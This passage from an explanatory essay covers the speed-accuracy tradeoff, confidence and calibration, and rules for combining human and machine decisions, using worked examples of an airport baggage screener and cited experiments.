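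Evans and colleagues suspected that people had seemed too cautious partly because of how the experiments were designed. Most had left a second or less between decisions, which makes the best strategy very hasty. The researchers had 80 students judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The next cloud appeared 0.8 seconds after a right answer and 2.6 seconds after a wrong one, and this longer delay after errors favours caution. The students were too cautious at first, but by about the tenth of 20 blocks their average threshold was close to the best one.

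That average combines students who were far too hasty with about as many who were far too cautious. A model in which everyone used the best threshold fitted the data worse than all three alternative models. So an employer can't count on people finding the right pace by themselves, even after several hundred decisions with immediate feedback. Screeners get much less feedback, since nobody tells them about most of the real weapons they miss.

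### What a deadline changes

When the goal is to maximize reward rate, the loss from delay grows gradually, but an answer that comes just after a deadline is worth nothing. To cope with a deadline, people can choose a lower threshold in advance and keep it fixed throughout the decision, or start with a high threshold and lower it as time runs out.

In this example, the model's v and s are again 1, and a person has exactly one second to decide. The figures below count late answers as failures.

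| Rule | Answers in time | Right and in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 1 | 75% | 66% |
| Fixed threshold of 0.65 (the best fixed one) | 96% | 75% |
| Threshold of 1, dropped to zero at one second | 100% | 83% |

The fixed threshold of 1 is too high, since a quarter of the answers come too late. Lowering it to 0.65 gets nearly all of them in on time, but it rushes the easy decisions unnecessarily. Under the last rule, the person answers as usual if the evidence is clear, and otherwise chooses whichever answer the evidence favors when time runs out. Those last-moment answers are right 67% of the time, which is much better than no answer.

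People can't time a drop in their threshold that exactly. Peter Frazier and Angela Yu showed in 2008 that people should start lowering their threshold earlier when the deadline is shorter or when they are unsure when it will come. Karşılar and colleagues reproduced both results in simulations.

A falling threshold also makes sense without a deadline if some cases are much harder than others. If a screener still can't decide after looking at a bag for 15 seconds, she probably won't be able to read the image at all, and she would do better to send the bag for a search. *Of monkeys and men* (Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) makes the general argument that the longer a decision takes, the more likely it is that the evidence is weak and the less likely it is that waiting further will help.

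An urgency signal grows with time and pushes the decision towards a threshold that stays fixed. If the signal adds equally to the support for both answers, either can reach the threshold with less evidence, and the result closely resembles a falling threshold. If the signal multiplies the evidence, it also multiplies the noise, so late decisions become more erratic. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* describes the urgency-gating model as one in which people barely accumulate evidence. They rely mostly on what they have just seen, with a memory of less than a quarter of a second, until the growing urgency makes them commit.

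### Whether thresholds really fall

Karşılar and colleagues tested the theory directly. Ten people judged the direction of moving dots, first without a time limit and then with limits of 800 and 1,000 milliseconds. They missed only 1.7% of deadlines with the shorter limit and 0.4% with the longer one, and their overall accuracy fell from about 93% to 90%. If they had been lowering their thresholds to zero, accuracy should have dropped steeply just before the deadline, but it was still 78% in the last 50 milliseconds before the shorter limit. Under the theory, people with a poorer sense of time should also have started to lose accuracy earlier, but they didn't.

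The small drop was no larger than a fixed threshold would produce if the evidence rate varied between trials. Karşılar and colleagues suggest that decisions of under a second may be too short for people to adjust a threshold partway through. But the 78% is weaker evidence than it looks, because in their own simulations of ideally falling thresholds, accuracy near the deadline never fell to 50%, and in the example above it was 67%.

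Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, came to the opposite conclusion. Their participants required less evidence as a deadline approached. Brain recordings showed preparation for the hand movement getting closer to a fixed level whatever the evidence was, as would be expected from an urgency signal. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* reviews similar evidence from monkeys. Neurons involved in a choice between two directions became steadily more active for both options, and the increase was steeper when the monkeys were under pressure to be fast. Under pressure, the activity was also higher from the start, which amounts to a lower initial threshold. The monkeys seem to have combined this lower threshold with urgency that grew over time.

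Reanalyses of older data mostly favour the fixed threshold. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) compared the models on data from humans and other primates in three kinds of task, and found more support overall for fixed thresholds. The result depended on factors such as how much practice the participants had had. Boehm and colleagues add that falling thresholds appeared more often after long practice. This complicates theories based on monkeys, who train far longer than the typical student volunteer. They also criticise several studies for attributing falling thresholds to people's wish to maximise rewards without varying the rewards, including one in which pay didn't depend on performance.

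Thura (2015), in *How to discriminate conclusively among different models of decision making?*, doubts, with some justification, that fitting curves to such data can show which model is correct. If the evidence is constant throughout a trial, a person who adds it up and a person who responds to the latest impression with growing urgency can produce very similar response times.

This dispute matters more when the evidence is poor. *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* (van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues, 2019) cites calculations in which the best fixed threshold earned almost as much as the ideal falling one, except when the evidence was extremely noisy. The one-second example is consistent with this. If the evidence rate were three times as high, the best fixed threshold would already give 99% correct answers in time, and lowering it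 as the deadline approached could add less than one percentage point. A screener therefore loses little by using one standard throughout when the image is clear, but loses more when it is murky.

Either way of coping with a deadline depends on judging how much time is left, and that judgment can be wrong. Van Maanen and colleagues raised people's body temperature by having them sit up to the neck in 38°C water, and asked them to choose which of two shapes flickered faster before a deadline they had learned earlier. Hot participants reproduced the learned interval as shorter than before, as if an internal clock were running fast. They also decided sooner, and in a linear ballistic accumulator fitted to their answers, a lower threshold accounted for this. Participants who underestimated the interval more made more errors, though the correlation was weak (0.20). Firefighters and soldiers in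 hot gear may therefore rush decisions because they think they have less time than they do.

For many urgent decisions, the deadline is visible. A driver waiting to turn left across traffic can see the oncoming car getting closer. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a study of such turns, models the driver with a threshold that depends on how many seconds away the car is. When the car is far off, the driver has time to collect plenty of evidence about whether the gap is big enough. As the car approaches, the threshold shrinks towards zero, because the turn also takes time.

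### Whether hurrying spoils the evidence

Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014), in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, found that emphasising speed lowered both the threshold, which is how much evidence people wait for, and the quality of that evidence. In the standard account, time pressure changes only the threshold. People in the study judged brightness, sometimes with the emphasis on speed and sometimes on accuracy. Both of the leading models fitted to the data gave this result, and so did a test that didn't rely on a model. The models also showed the same pattern in a task about recognising words and another about remembering them.

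The letter experiment by Mittelstädt and colleagues, in which hurrying quadrupled the error rate, fits this pattern. In their model, the threshold was more than a third lower in the speed blocks, and the evidence rate was 31% lower in one version of the task and 24% lower in the other. The time spent seeing the letter and moving also fell by 35 to 38 milliseconds, so nearly half of the 77 milliseconds people saved came from outside the decision itself. These figures are rough because the model fitted the speed blocks less well than the accuracy blocks.

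If hurrying does lower the evidence rate, forecasts that allow only for a lower threshold will overestimate accuracy. Suppose a screener halves her threshold from 1 to 0.5. She would be right 73% of the time if her evidence rate stayed at 1, but only 67% of the time if hurrying also cut the rate to 0.7, and she wouldn't be any faster.

Results from other experiments are mixed on whether emphasizing speed lowers the evidence rate. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* found strong evidence that instructions changed the children's thresholds, and equally clear evidence that they did not change the evidence rate. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* estimated a higher evidence rate under speed instructions. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*,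 emphasizing speed lowered the evidence rate only at the beginning of training, while its effect on the threshold lasted. This suggests that practice protects people from some of the harm of speed pressure.

It is also unclear what a lower evidence rate would mean. *Vision for the blind* calls such findings the most challenging for the model, which doesn't explain why settling for less evidence should make the evidence worse. One possible explanation, which *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* attributes to Philip Smith and Simon Lilburn, is that the evidence rate changes during a decision. If the evidence starts out poor and improves as the brain processes the image, a person who hurries uses mostly the poor early evidence. Fitting a model with a constant rate would then give a lower average, even though hurrying had not affected the person's eyesight or concentration.

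### Narrower attention and simpler rules

Someone handling an emergency has many sources of information, not the single kind considered so far, and may ignore some of them under pressure. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued that people who are highly aroused use a narrower range of cues. This helps as long as they drop only irrelevant cues, but it does harm once they start to drop useful ones. A screener in a hurry might check the dark shape in the middle of a bag and never look at the edges.

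Hurrying doesn't reliably shut out distractions, though. In the experiment by Mittelstädt and colleagues, a letter in a misleading position slowed people down more when they were hurrying, while misleading neighbours slowed them down less. In the model, this happens because the position's influence peaks about 50 milliseconds into the process and then fades, while the neighbours' influence peaks at around 120 milliseconds. Which distraction does more harm therefore depends partly on when the person answers.

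People also switch to simpler rules. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose between gambles, with and without time limits. People mainly worked faster under moderate pressure, but under severe pressure they focused on part of the information and compared the gambles one feature at a time, instead of working out the overall value of each.

In computer simulations by the same researchers, a thorough method that weighed everything was the most accurate when there was time to finish it. When time was very short, it did worse than rules that started with the most important feature and eliminated options from there, because it had often not got far enough to give a useful answer. Changing method can therefore soften the effect of a deadline. The diffusion model, with its single stream of evidence, leaves this out.

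### Experts who decide quickly

In the 1980s Gary Klein, an American psychologist, interviewed fire crew commanders about decisions they had often made in under a minute. They said they had rarely compared options. Usually they recognised the kind of fire, thought of one plan, imagined how it would go, and carried it out unless they foresaw a problem. Klein concluded that experience lets people choose well without the slow comparison that decision-making textbooks recommended. The interviews, held afterwards, are good evidence of how the commanders thought they had decided, but can't show how often another minute would have led to a better plan.

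The diffusion model can explain experts' speed as a higher rate of evidence accumulation, gained through years of practice. A 2004 golf experiment is harder to reconcile with the tradeoff. Sian Beilock and colleagues asked novices and skilled golfers to putt either quickly or with as much care as they liked. The novices did worse when they hurried, but the skilled golfers did better. The researchers' explanation was that extra time let the experts attend to the details of a movement they perform best without such attention. This may also apply to a practised action like braking, but it is a poor guide to judgements that depend on finding more information.

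Chess is closer to that kind of judgement, and even the best players blunder more often when they have less time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to find serious blunders in games between grandmasters. They counted about five per thousand moves in normal-pace games, when players had hours to think, and about seven per thousand in rapid games, when they had less than half an hour each.

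## Certainty and how it differs from accuracy

Certainty is the probability that a person, when deciding, gives to being right. Psychologists usually call it confidence. A chess player who blunders in a hurry, for example, usually discovers the mistake only when the opponent replies, and until then has only this certainty to go by. Accuracy is the share of right answers over many decisions, and nobody knows it until someone checks the answers.

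Calibration is the match between certainty and accuracy. If a well-calibrated screener is 90% certain about each of 100 bags, she will judge about 90 of them correctly. A single bag can't show how well calibrated she is. A screener who judges 80% of bags correctly and says "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but her certainty doesn't help identify which bags need a second look. To be useful for that, her certainty has to be higher when she is right than when she is wrong, which psychologists call resolution.

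### Lucky guesses, confident errors and unused answers

Suppose a screener sees a dark shape in a bag and has no idea what it is, but presses "stop" just before the belt moves. The bag turns out to contain a knife. Her record shows a hit, just as it would if she had recognised the knife, but she couldn't expect to do as well with the next bag.

An error is more dangerous when the person making it feels sure, because they have no reason to ask a colleague. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence* describes a listening task with the difficulty adjusted so that people were right about 84% of the time. They were less confident when they were wrong, but their average rating for wrong answers was still between "guess" and "sure correct", meaning they typically thought those answers were more likely right than wrong.

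Experts have a similar problem. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* compared fingerprint examiners' ratings with their accuracy on 200 pairs of prints. Their average confidence in a pair was very closely related to how hard they thought it was (a correlation of −0.91), but much less closely related to their accuracy (0.52). Every answer was right for 118 of the pairs, so accuracy varied little, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was if anything weaker among the remaining pairs.

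Someone can also be right without being certain enough to act. An air-defence crew may correctly judge that an approaching aircraft is hostile, but hold fire because they are only 70% sure. A researcher who asked for their best guess would mark it correct, even though the aircraft got through.

### Why quick answers feel surer but hurrying doesn't help

People are usually more confident in answers that come quickly. The fingerprint examiners were less confident about pairs that took them longer (a correlation of −0.59). But confidence tends to fall when experimenters make people hurry.

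The drift diffusion model can explain both if some images are harder than others. Suppose half of a screener's images are easy, with an evidence rate of 2, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.5, and she can't tell beforehand which kind she has. With the noise s at 1, the model gives these shares of correct answers, which are also how certain she would be if she were perfectly calibrated:

| Decision time | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 0.5 |
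|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 90% | 75% |
| 1 s | 82% | 67% |
| 2 s | 75% | 63% |

Certainty decreases from the top to the bottom of each column because slower decisions are more likely to involve hard images. With a threshold of 1, about two-thirds of the decisions that end after a quarter of a second involve easy images, compared with only 7% of those that end after two seconds. When she hurries, she moves from the middle column to the right-hand one and bases every answer on less evidence. Her average decision time drops from 0.70 to 0.22 seconds, and her accuracy and average certainty both drop from 86% to 75%.

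The link with time may have other causes. If the threshold falls during a decision, slow answers rest on less evidence, as in one of the models of left-turning drivers in *How Sure is the Driver?* People may also use a rule of thumb that slow answers are probably wrong. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* discusses both explanations, along with the idea that people consider elapsed time when estimating how likely they are to be right.

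In an older theory, the balance-of-evidence model that the psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed in 1979, two counters race as in the linear ballistic accumulator. Certainty depends on the winner's lead at the finish, not on the time taken. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, tested this idea on four people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A model that combined the winner's lead with the time taken fitted their confidence far better than models that used only one of the two.

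### Confidence under time pressure

Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, had 32 people judge the direction of moving dots, with instructions to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. After each choice, they rated their confidence by pressing one of six buttons. They took 650 milliseconds in the speed blocks and 832 in the accuracy blocks. Hurrying lowered their accuracy from 78.8% to 76.2% and their average confidence from 4.65 to 4.55 out of six.

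The drop in confidence was reliable but very small. A supervisor who depended on screeners to say when they felt rushed might get almost no reports, although accuracy also fell only slightly in this experiment.

Surprisingly, people's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when they were hurried. Desender and colleagues measured this with a ratio that equals 1 when a person's confidence reflects all the information behind their choices. The ratio was 0.74 in the speed blocks and 0.51 in the accuracy blocks.

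In 2010 the American psychologists Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer had found the same pattern with six people, who compared the lengths of lines and the populations of cities. The participants rated their certainty from 50% to 100%, in some sessions emphasizing speed and in others accuracy. Time pressure made them less accurate and less confident, but their ratings better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In *Post choice information integration as a causal determinant of confidence*, Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015) treat this improvement as a major test for theories of confidence and argue that the balance-of-evidence model has trouble explaining it.

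### Evidence that arrives after the choice

The explanation may be that people keep gathering evidence after they answer. In the model with an evidence rate of 1, a threshold of 1 and no variation in difficulty, a screener is 88% certain of her answer when she makes it, whether it is right or wrong. Evidence from the next 0.3 seconds will on average support a right answer and count against a wrong one. If it arrives at its average rate, her certainty rises to 93% for a right answer and falls to 80% for a wrong one.

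If she hurries and uses a threshold of 0.5, she starts out 73% certain. After the same 0.3 seconds, she is 83% certain if she was right and 60% if she was wrong, so the gap grows to 23 points. Errors made in haste are easier to notice because they rested on little evidence. When Desender and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, the strength of the later evidence relative to the earlier evidence was about the same in both kinds of block, so hurrying hadn't made people better at judging their own decisions.

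Moran and colleagues tested the idea directly in three experiments by changing what people could see after they had chosen. This affected how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* reports a similar result. Changes made after people had probably decided had little effect on their ability to see the difference but did affect how well their confidence tracked it. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, models in which evidence kept building up after the choice fitted 13 of 15 patients better than models in which it stopped at the choice. On average, the best fit placed the confidence judgement 0.3 seconds after the choice.

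People sometimes act on this late evidence. In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, four participants answered by moving a handle to one of four targets, each of which combined a direction with high or low confidence. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but participants still swerved to a different target on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials. The last 400 milliseconds or so of the display came too late to affect the first choice but influenced these changes of mind. Participants changed their confidence more often than their direction, and for three of the four, changing direction corrected more errors than it caused.

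A screener who notices a mistake half a second after pressing the key can call the bag back. Some missiles can't be recalled after launch, so it may not help an air-defence crew that people's confidence better separates their correct decisions from their errors when they decide in a hurry.

### Whether confidence is a second judgement

On a rival view, confidence is a separate judgement in which people assess their own decision much as they might assess someone else's. This view gains support from observations that people can do better than chance while insisting they are guessing, and can feel quite sure about truly ambiguous evidence. Referees' comments published with *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* also cite "compelling evidence" from brain scans and brain injuries that choices and judgements about those choices rely on distinct circuits.

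In reply, van den Berg and colleagues note that most experiments ask for confidence after the choice. By then, people have a little more evidence, so confidence and choice will seem to diverge even if one process produces both. When the researchers compared confidence at the start and end of the movement, they found such a gap. This weakens one argument for a second judgement but doesn't rule out that judgement. Their model also overestimated confidence when the motion was weakest.

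People tend to give high confidence ratings faster than low ones, which researchers have taken as support for models in which confidence draws on evidence processed after the choice. But Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, examined three large datasets and found that people were fastest with whichever rating they used most, high or low. The timing of ratings therefore doesn't settle whether these models are right. Lee, Daunizeau and Pezzulo (2023), in *Evidence or Confidence*, write that no computational model of confidence is yet widely accepted.

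The dispute matters in practice because, if confidence is a judgement separate from the choice, something such as a machine that sounds very sure could distort a person's confidence without changing their choice.

### What a machine's agreement is worth

A screener who thinks a bag is harmless will feel surer when the software raises no alarm. Her added confidence is justified only to the extent that the software's errors are independent of her own. For example, if a pistol lying edge-on looks like a metal strip and misleads both her and the software, their agreement is very weak evidence that the bag is harmless. It is even weaker if she saw the software's result first and looked less carefully because of it.

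Agreement between people can lose its value in the same way if one machine advises them all. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people identify targets from a simulated drone, with a coloured marker showing an AI's opinion. When a fast AI assistant was wrong, people were right only 50.2% of the time. The researchers then combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight, which reached only 74% accuracy. They attribute this to shared errors, which is plausible, but the team result is weak evidence for it, because if each person is right half the time, a simple majority vote gains nothing from extra people even when their errors are fully independent.

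*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed, which can improve or worsen their calibration. Suppose a screener is right 75% of the time and the software always displays 95% confidence. Moving from 60% to 70% certain would improve her calibration, but moving from 75% to 85% would make her overconfident.

In the study, people whose calibration got worse took correct advice from the AI less often and made more errors, because higher confidence in themselves made them stick to their own answers. An AI that displays high confidence can therefore make people less willing to follow it, if they become more confident themselves without adopting its answer.

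### The certainty an action requires

How certain someone needs to be depends on what happens if they are wrong. If acting needlessly costs F and failing to act when necessary costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability that it is necessary exceeds

F/(F + M)

If missing a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a needless search, a screener should have a bag searched whenever the chance of a weapon is above about 0.1%. A screener who is 95% certain that a bag is harmless should still have it searched, because the remaining 5% chance is far above that threshold. A crew deciding whether to shoot down an aircraft that might be an airliner needs to be far more certain before acting, because shooting down an airliner would do enormous harm.

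People can adjust to such stakes fairly well when the stakes are explicit. In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, the points scheme made a "high confidence" target worth choosing only when the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The researchers estimated that the four participants used cut-offs between 71% and 78%, which was slightly too cautious.

Outside the laboratory, a rule or professional duty often sets the standard. US soldiers in Iraq in 2003 carried a card that required "positive identification" before they fired, defined as reasonable certainty that they were aiming at a legitimate military target. The card gave no percentage, so two soldiers with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether it met the standard.

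A person's own standard of certainty may also fall as time runs out. Lee and colleagues propose that people deliberate until their certainty reaches a target, and that this target falls as they put more time and effort into the decision. A legal standard, however, doesn't fall as a missile gets closer. A crew that is 85% certain when its rules require about 95% has to keep looking, and if there isn't enough time, it faces the speed-certainty dilemma.

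A machine's agreement might raise the crew's certainty to 96% in a second. But if the machine used the same ambiguous radar track, the crew may feel certain enough to fire with hardly any more evidence than before.

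## Ways for a person and a machine to decide in parallel

A person and a machine decide in parallel when both work on the same decision at the same time. For example, software might analyse an X-ray image while a screener looks at it. If she needs three seconds and the software needs 0.2, they take 3.2 seconds one after the other and three seconds in parallel. With a machine this fast, working in parallel saves hardly any time by itself. Much more depends on when she sees the software's answer and what happens if it differs from hers.

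Blaha suggests describing a human-machine team as two interacting decision loops, one for the person and one for the machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses paired loops, which may run at very different speeds, to look for weak points in an invented air traffic control system. In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the controller and the software each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller can use either plan, but the software's plan is no help if the controller can't understand it in time, perhaps because it is too complicated or keeps changing. The time a person needs to understand a machine's answer therefore matters as well as the time the machine needs to compute it.

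Two answers produced in parallel aren't necessarily independent. If the software draws its frame after 0.2 seconds, the screener does nearly all her looking with the frame in view. To get an independent answer from her, the airport has to hide the software's result until she has answered.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What sets the total time | What sets the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | The machine's time, plus the time the person takes to read and check its answer | How well the person tells good advice from bad |
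| Advice-after | The person's time for an initial answer, plus any time spent reconsidering | Both accuracies, and which conflicting advice the person accepts |
| Independent answers, combined by a rule | The slower of the two, plus any time for settling disagreements | Both accuracies, the overlap between their errors, and how well the rule settles disagreements |
| First finisher acts | The faster of the two | The accuracy of whichever finishes first |
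| Machine acts unless vetoed | The machine's time plus the veto window | The machine's accuracy, plus the errors the person stops, minus the correct actions the person stops |

In the examples that follow, the screener classifies 85% of images correctly after three seconds, and the software classifies 90% correctly after 0.2 seconds. Each rate is the same whether or not the image contains a weapon.

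If she saw the software's answer first, she could accept it at a glance. If that took half a second, she would finish after 0.7 seconds and be right 90% of the time, as often as the software. To be more accurate, she would have to examine the image herself, which would use up most of the time saved.

With advice-after, the person decides before seeing the software's answer. Researchers have tried this order to stop people from simply accepting bad advice. It adds little time when the two answers match, but when they differ, the person must decide whether to change their mind.

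### What agreement adds

Now the screener and the software answer independently, and neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Both are right in 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%. Since there are only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match. They therefore agree in 78% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 98% of the time.

In the other 22%, the software is right more often than the screener, but only 61% of the time. If the airport always sides with the software, overall accuracy is 76.5% + 13.5% = 90%, which the software achieves alone in a fifteenth of the time. The screener's work hasn't improved accuracy, but it has shown which answers are worth checking again.

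To beat the software, someone has to settle more than 61% of the disagreements correctly. If a longer look settles 80% of them correctly, overall accuracy rises to about 94%. If that look takes five seconds, the average time per bag rises only from 3 to 4.1 seconds, but each disputed bag takes eight. A planner with a six-second limit who checked only the average could miss that every disputed bag would run over the limit.

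A different rule may be better if one kind of error is worse than the other. If the belt diverts a bag whenever either the screener or the software flags a weapon, it stops 98.5% of weapons but also 23.5% of harmless bags. If it diverts only the bags that both flag, it stops 76.5% of weapons and 1.5% of harmless bags. Diverting a bag when either one flags it is also quick for dangerous bags, since the belt can act on the software's alarm after 0.2 seconds. Under this rule, the belt has to wait for both answers before letting a bag through.

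### When they make the same mistakes

The 94% depends on the errors being independent. In the table below, the screener is still right 85% of the time and the software 90%, but they are wrong together more often.

| Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree | Final accuracy if a longer look settles 80% of disagreements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (independent) | 78% | 98% | 94% |
| 5% | 85% | 94% | 92% |
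| 10% | 95% | 89% | 89% |

In the bottom row, the screener makes every mistake the software makes and some of her own. The images they both get wrong never get a longer look, because only a disagreement prompts one. The longer looks that do happen can only do harm, since the software is right in every disagreement. An airport that took frequent agreement as a sign of quality would prefer this arrangement, even though it is the worst of the three.

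Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a simple rule for combining independent answers. If a person and a machine agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person decides without being influenced by either. For a person's accuracy p and a machine's accuracy q, with independent errors, the rule gives

accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the two people are right, and where only the machine and the second person are right. In the screener example, the total is 95%, compared with 94% for a majority vote among three screeners. The rule needs 1.22 people per image on average, while the majority vote needs about 2.3, even if the third screener looks only when the first two disagree.

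The rule was tested on six existing sets of human and machine answers, covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. It was more accurate than a three-person majority on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than the combination on all six sets.

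Shared errors help explain this. Berger and colleagues measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two deciders agree only as often as chance would produce given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. In the table above, kappa rises from 0 to 0.32 and then 0.77. People and machines agreed more often than chance in all six datasets, and Berger and colleagues' model predicted that with this much overlap the combination would beat the people but not the machine. The researchers still recommend the combination where the machine can't be left to decide alone, partly because at least one person approves every final answer.

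A better way to settle disagreements is to bring in new evidence. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists discussed suspicious mammograms with access to the woman's medical history. Karin Dembrower, who led the trial, and her colleagues calculated that replacing one of two radiologists with AI would eliminate 100,000 readings per 100,000 women and add 1,562 discussions (reported in Diagnostic Imaging, 2023). Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the added discussions would take only as long as about 7,800 readings.

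AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussions led to a recall for 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. The AI may have raised more false alarms, or the radiologists may have given its alarms too little weight. The recall rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Independent answers compared with advice

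*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better when they answer independently of a machine or when they receive its advice. It compared the same combination rule with ordinary AI advice, using ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking at skin lesions, endoscopists watching colonoscopy videos, and members of the public judging headlines and online reviews.

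Their model of advice assumes that a person keeps an answer the machine agrees with. When the two conflict, H is the chance that the person accepts the machine's answer if it is right, and F is the chance of accepting it if it is wrong:

accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

On average, people accepted conflicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. At these rates, the screener's accuracy would rise from 85% to about 88%, still less than if she had copied the advice every time.

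Berger and colleagues treat this as a signal detection problem in which the person tries to detect good advice. H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate, and the average rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. The response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z is the same conversion into standard deviations used for d′. Here c is about 0.6, and a positive value means that people lean towards rejecting advice.

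These two weaknesses need different remedies. If the screener became more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it, she could reach at most about 90.3%, barely better than the software alone. To improve much more, she would have to get better at recognising when the software is wrong.

When a person and an AI answered independently and a second person broke ties, accuracy was higher than when the AI advised the person in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. In another 16 comparisons, where the AI also explained its advice, independent answers with a tiebreaker were more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three losses came from spotting fake hotel reviews, a task in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

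The combination did better because tiebreakers chose the machine's answer in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice as often as people accepted correct conflicting advice. But when the machine was wrong, tiebreakers chose the right answer only 47% of the time, while people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Independent answers did better overall because the machines were right in 77% of cases. If a machine's errors were especially harmful, advice might be safer.

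In the screener example, those tiebreaking rates give a final accuracy of 90%, compared with 95% under the formula for independent errors. The comparison is rough because many people in the datasets were less accurate than this screener. But the tiebreakers were right less than half the time when the machine was wrong, probably because they struggled with the same difficult cases.

The comparison also favors the combination, which uses a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, while the advised person works alone. Berger and colleagues simulated the tiebreaker by recombining answers that people had already given separately, so nobody knew that a colleague and a machine had disagreed. The main results cover accuracy but not decision times, so they don't show how well the method would work under a deadline.

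Suppose each screener takes two seconds on half the images and four on the other half. If a second screener acts as tiebreaker and starts only after the first disagrees with the software, a rough calculation gives an average decision time of about 3.7 seconds. If both start at once, and the decision is final as soon as one of them agrees with the software or both disagree with it, the average falls to about 2.7 seconds. Accuracy stays the same as long as quick and slow answers are equally good, but two screeners have to look at every bag.

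### When the first answer counts

In a race model, two deciders work separately and the one that finishes first determines the answer. Psychologists developed such models for processes inside one person's head, and *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* (Hsieh, Fifić and Yang, 2020) explains how they apply to two people. Suppose two equally accurate screeners each take two or four seconds with equal probability. Each averages three seconds, but the first answer arrives after 2.5 seconds on average, because the pair is slow only when both screeners are slow. Statisticians call this gain, which occurs without either screener speeding up, statistical facilitation.

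This gain requires their finishing times to overlap. A screener who needs about three seconds almost never answers before software that needs 0.2 seconds. If the first answer counts, the pair decides in 0.2 seconds with the software's accuracy of 90%, regardless of how accurate she is. If the software were only 60% accurate, the pair would be too.

Dandach, Carli and Bullo (2010), in *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation*, analysed groups of identical, independent deciders in which the first answer becomes the group's decision. As the group grows, its decision time approaches the earliest moment at which any member could answer. Its accuracy then depends on how accurate the earliest answers are, not on the members' overall accuracy. If early answers are more often right than wrong, a large enough group is almost certain to be right, but if they are more often wrong,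 adding members makes the group less accurate. A majority vote can't finish as early, but its error rate falls exponentially with group size if each member's error rate is low enough.

Hurried people tend to give wrong answers faster than correct ones, as Rafiei and Rahnev found in a task with striped patches. Using whichever answer came first from a group of hurried people would therefore tend to favor errors.

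Race models can also test whether two deciders work separately. If they do, the chance that the pair has answered by a given time can't exceed the sum of the two members' separate chances. For example, if one person answers within a second on 20% of trials and the other on 30%, the pair can answer within a second on at most 50%. Hsieh and colleagues describe an experiment by Allison Brennan and James Enns in which pairs counted targets on a screen faster than this limit allows, so the members must have helped each other.

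Similar tests of people working with machines have been less encouraging. *Workload Capacity* (Yamani and McCarley, 2016) found that an automated aid sped up people's responses in a quick decision task, and that people didn't delay their own decisions to wait for it. But in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students sorted shapes into near-circles and ellipses with suggestions on the screen, and even correct suggestions generally didn't change their efficiency. An aid that was right 82% of the time didn't make them reliably faster than having no aid.

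*Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* (Bennett, Hedley and colleagues, 2023) describes an arcade game in which two players moved paddles to stop falling balls. Human pairs and human–machine pairs both did worse than the benchmark for two players who don't affect each other. Human pairs came closer to this benchmark when they were told to collaborate than when they competed, but collaboration made less difference with a machine partner. Catching balls isn't much like judging an X-ray image, but the result is a reason not to calculate a team's performance from how well its members do alone.

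### When the machine acts unless someone objects

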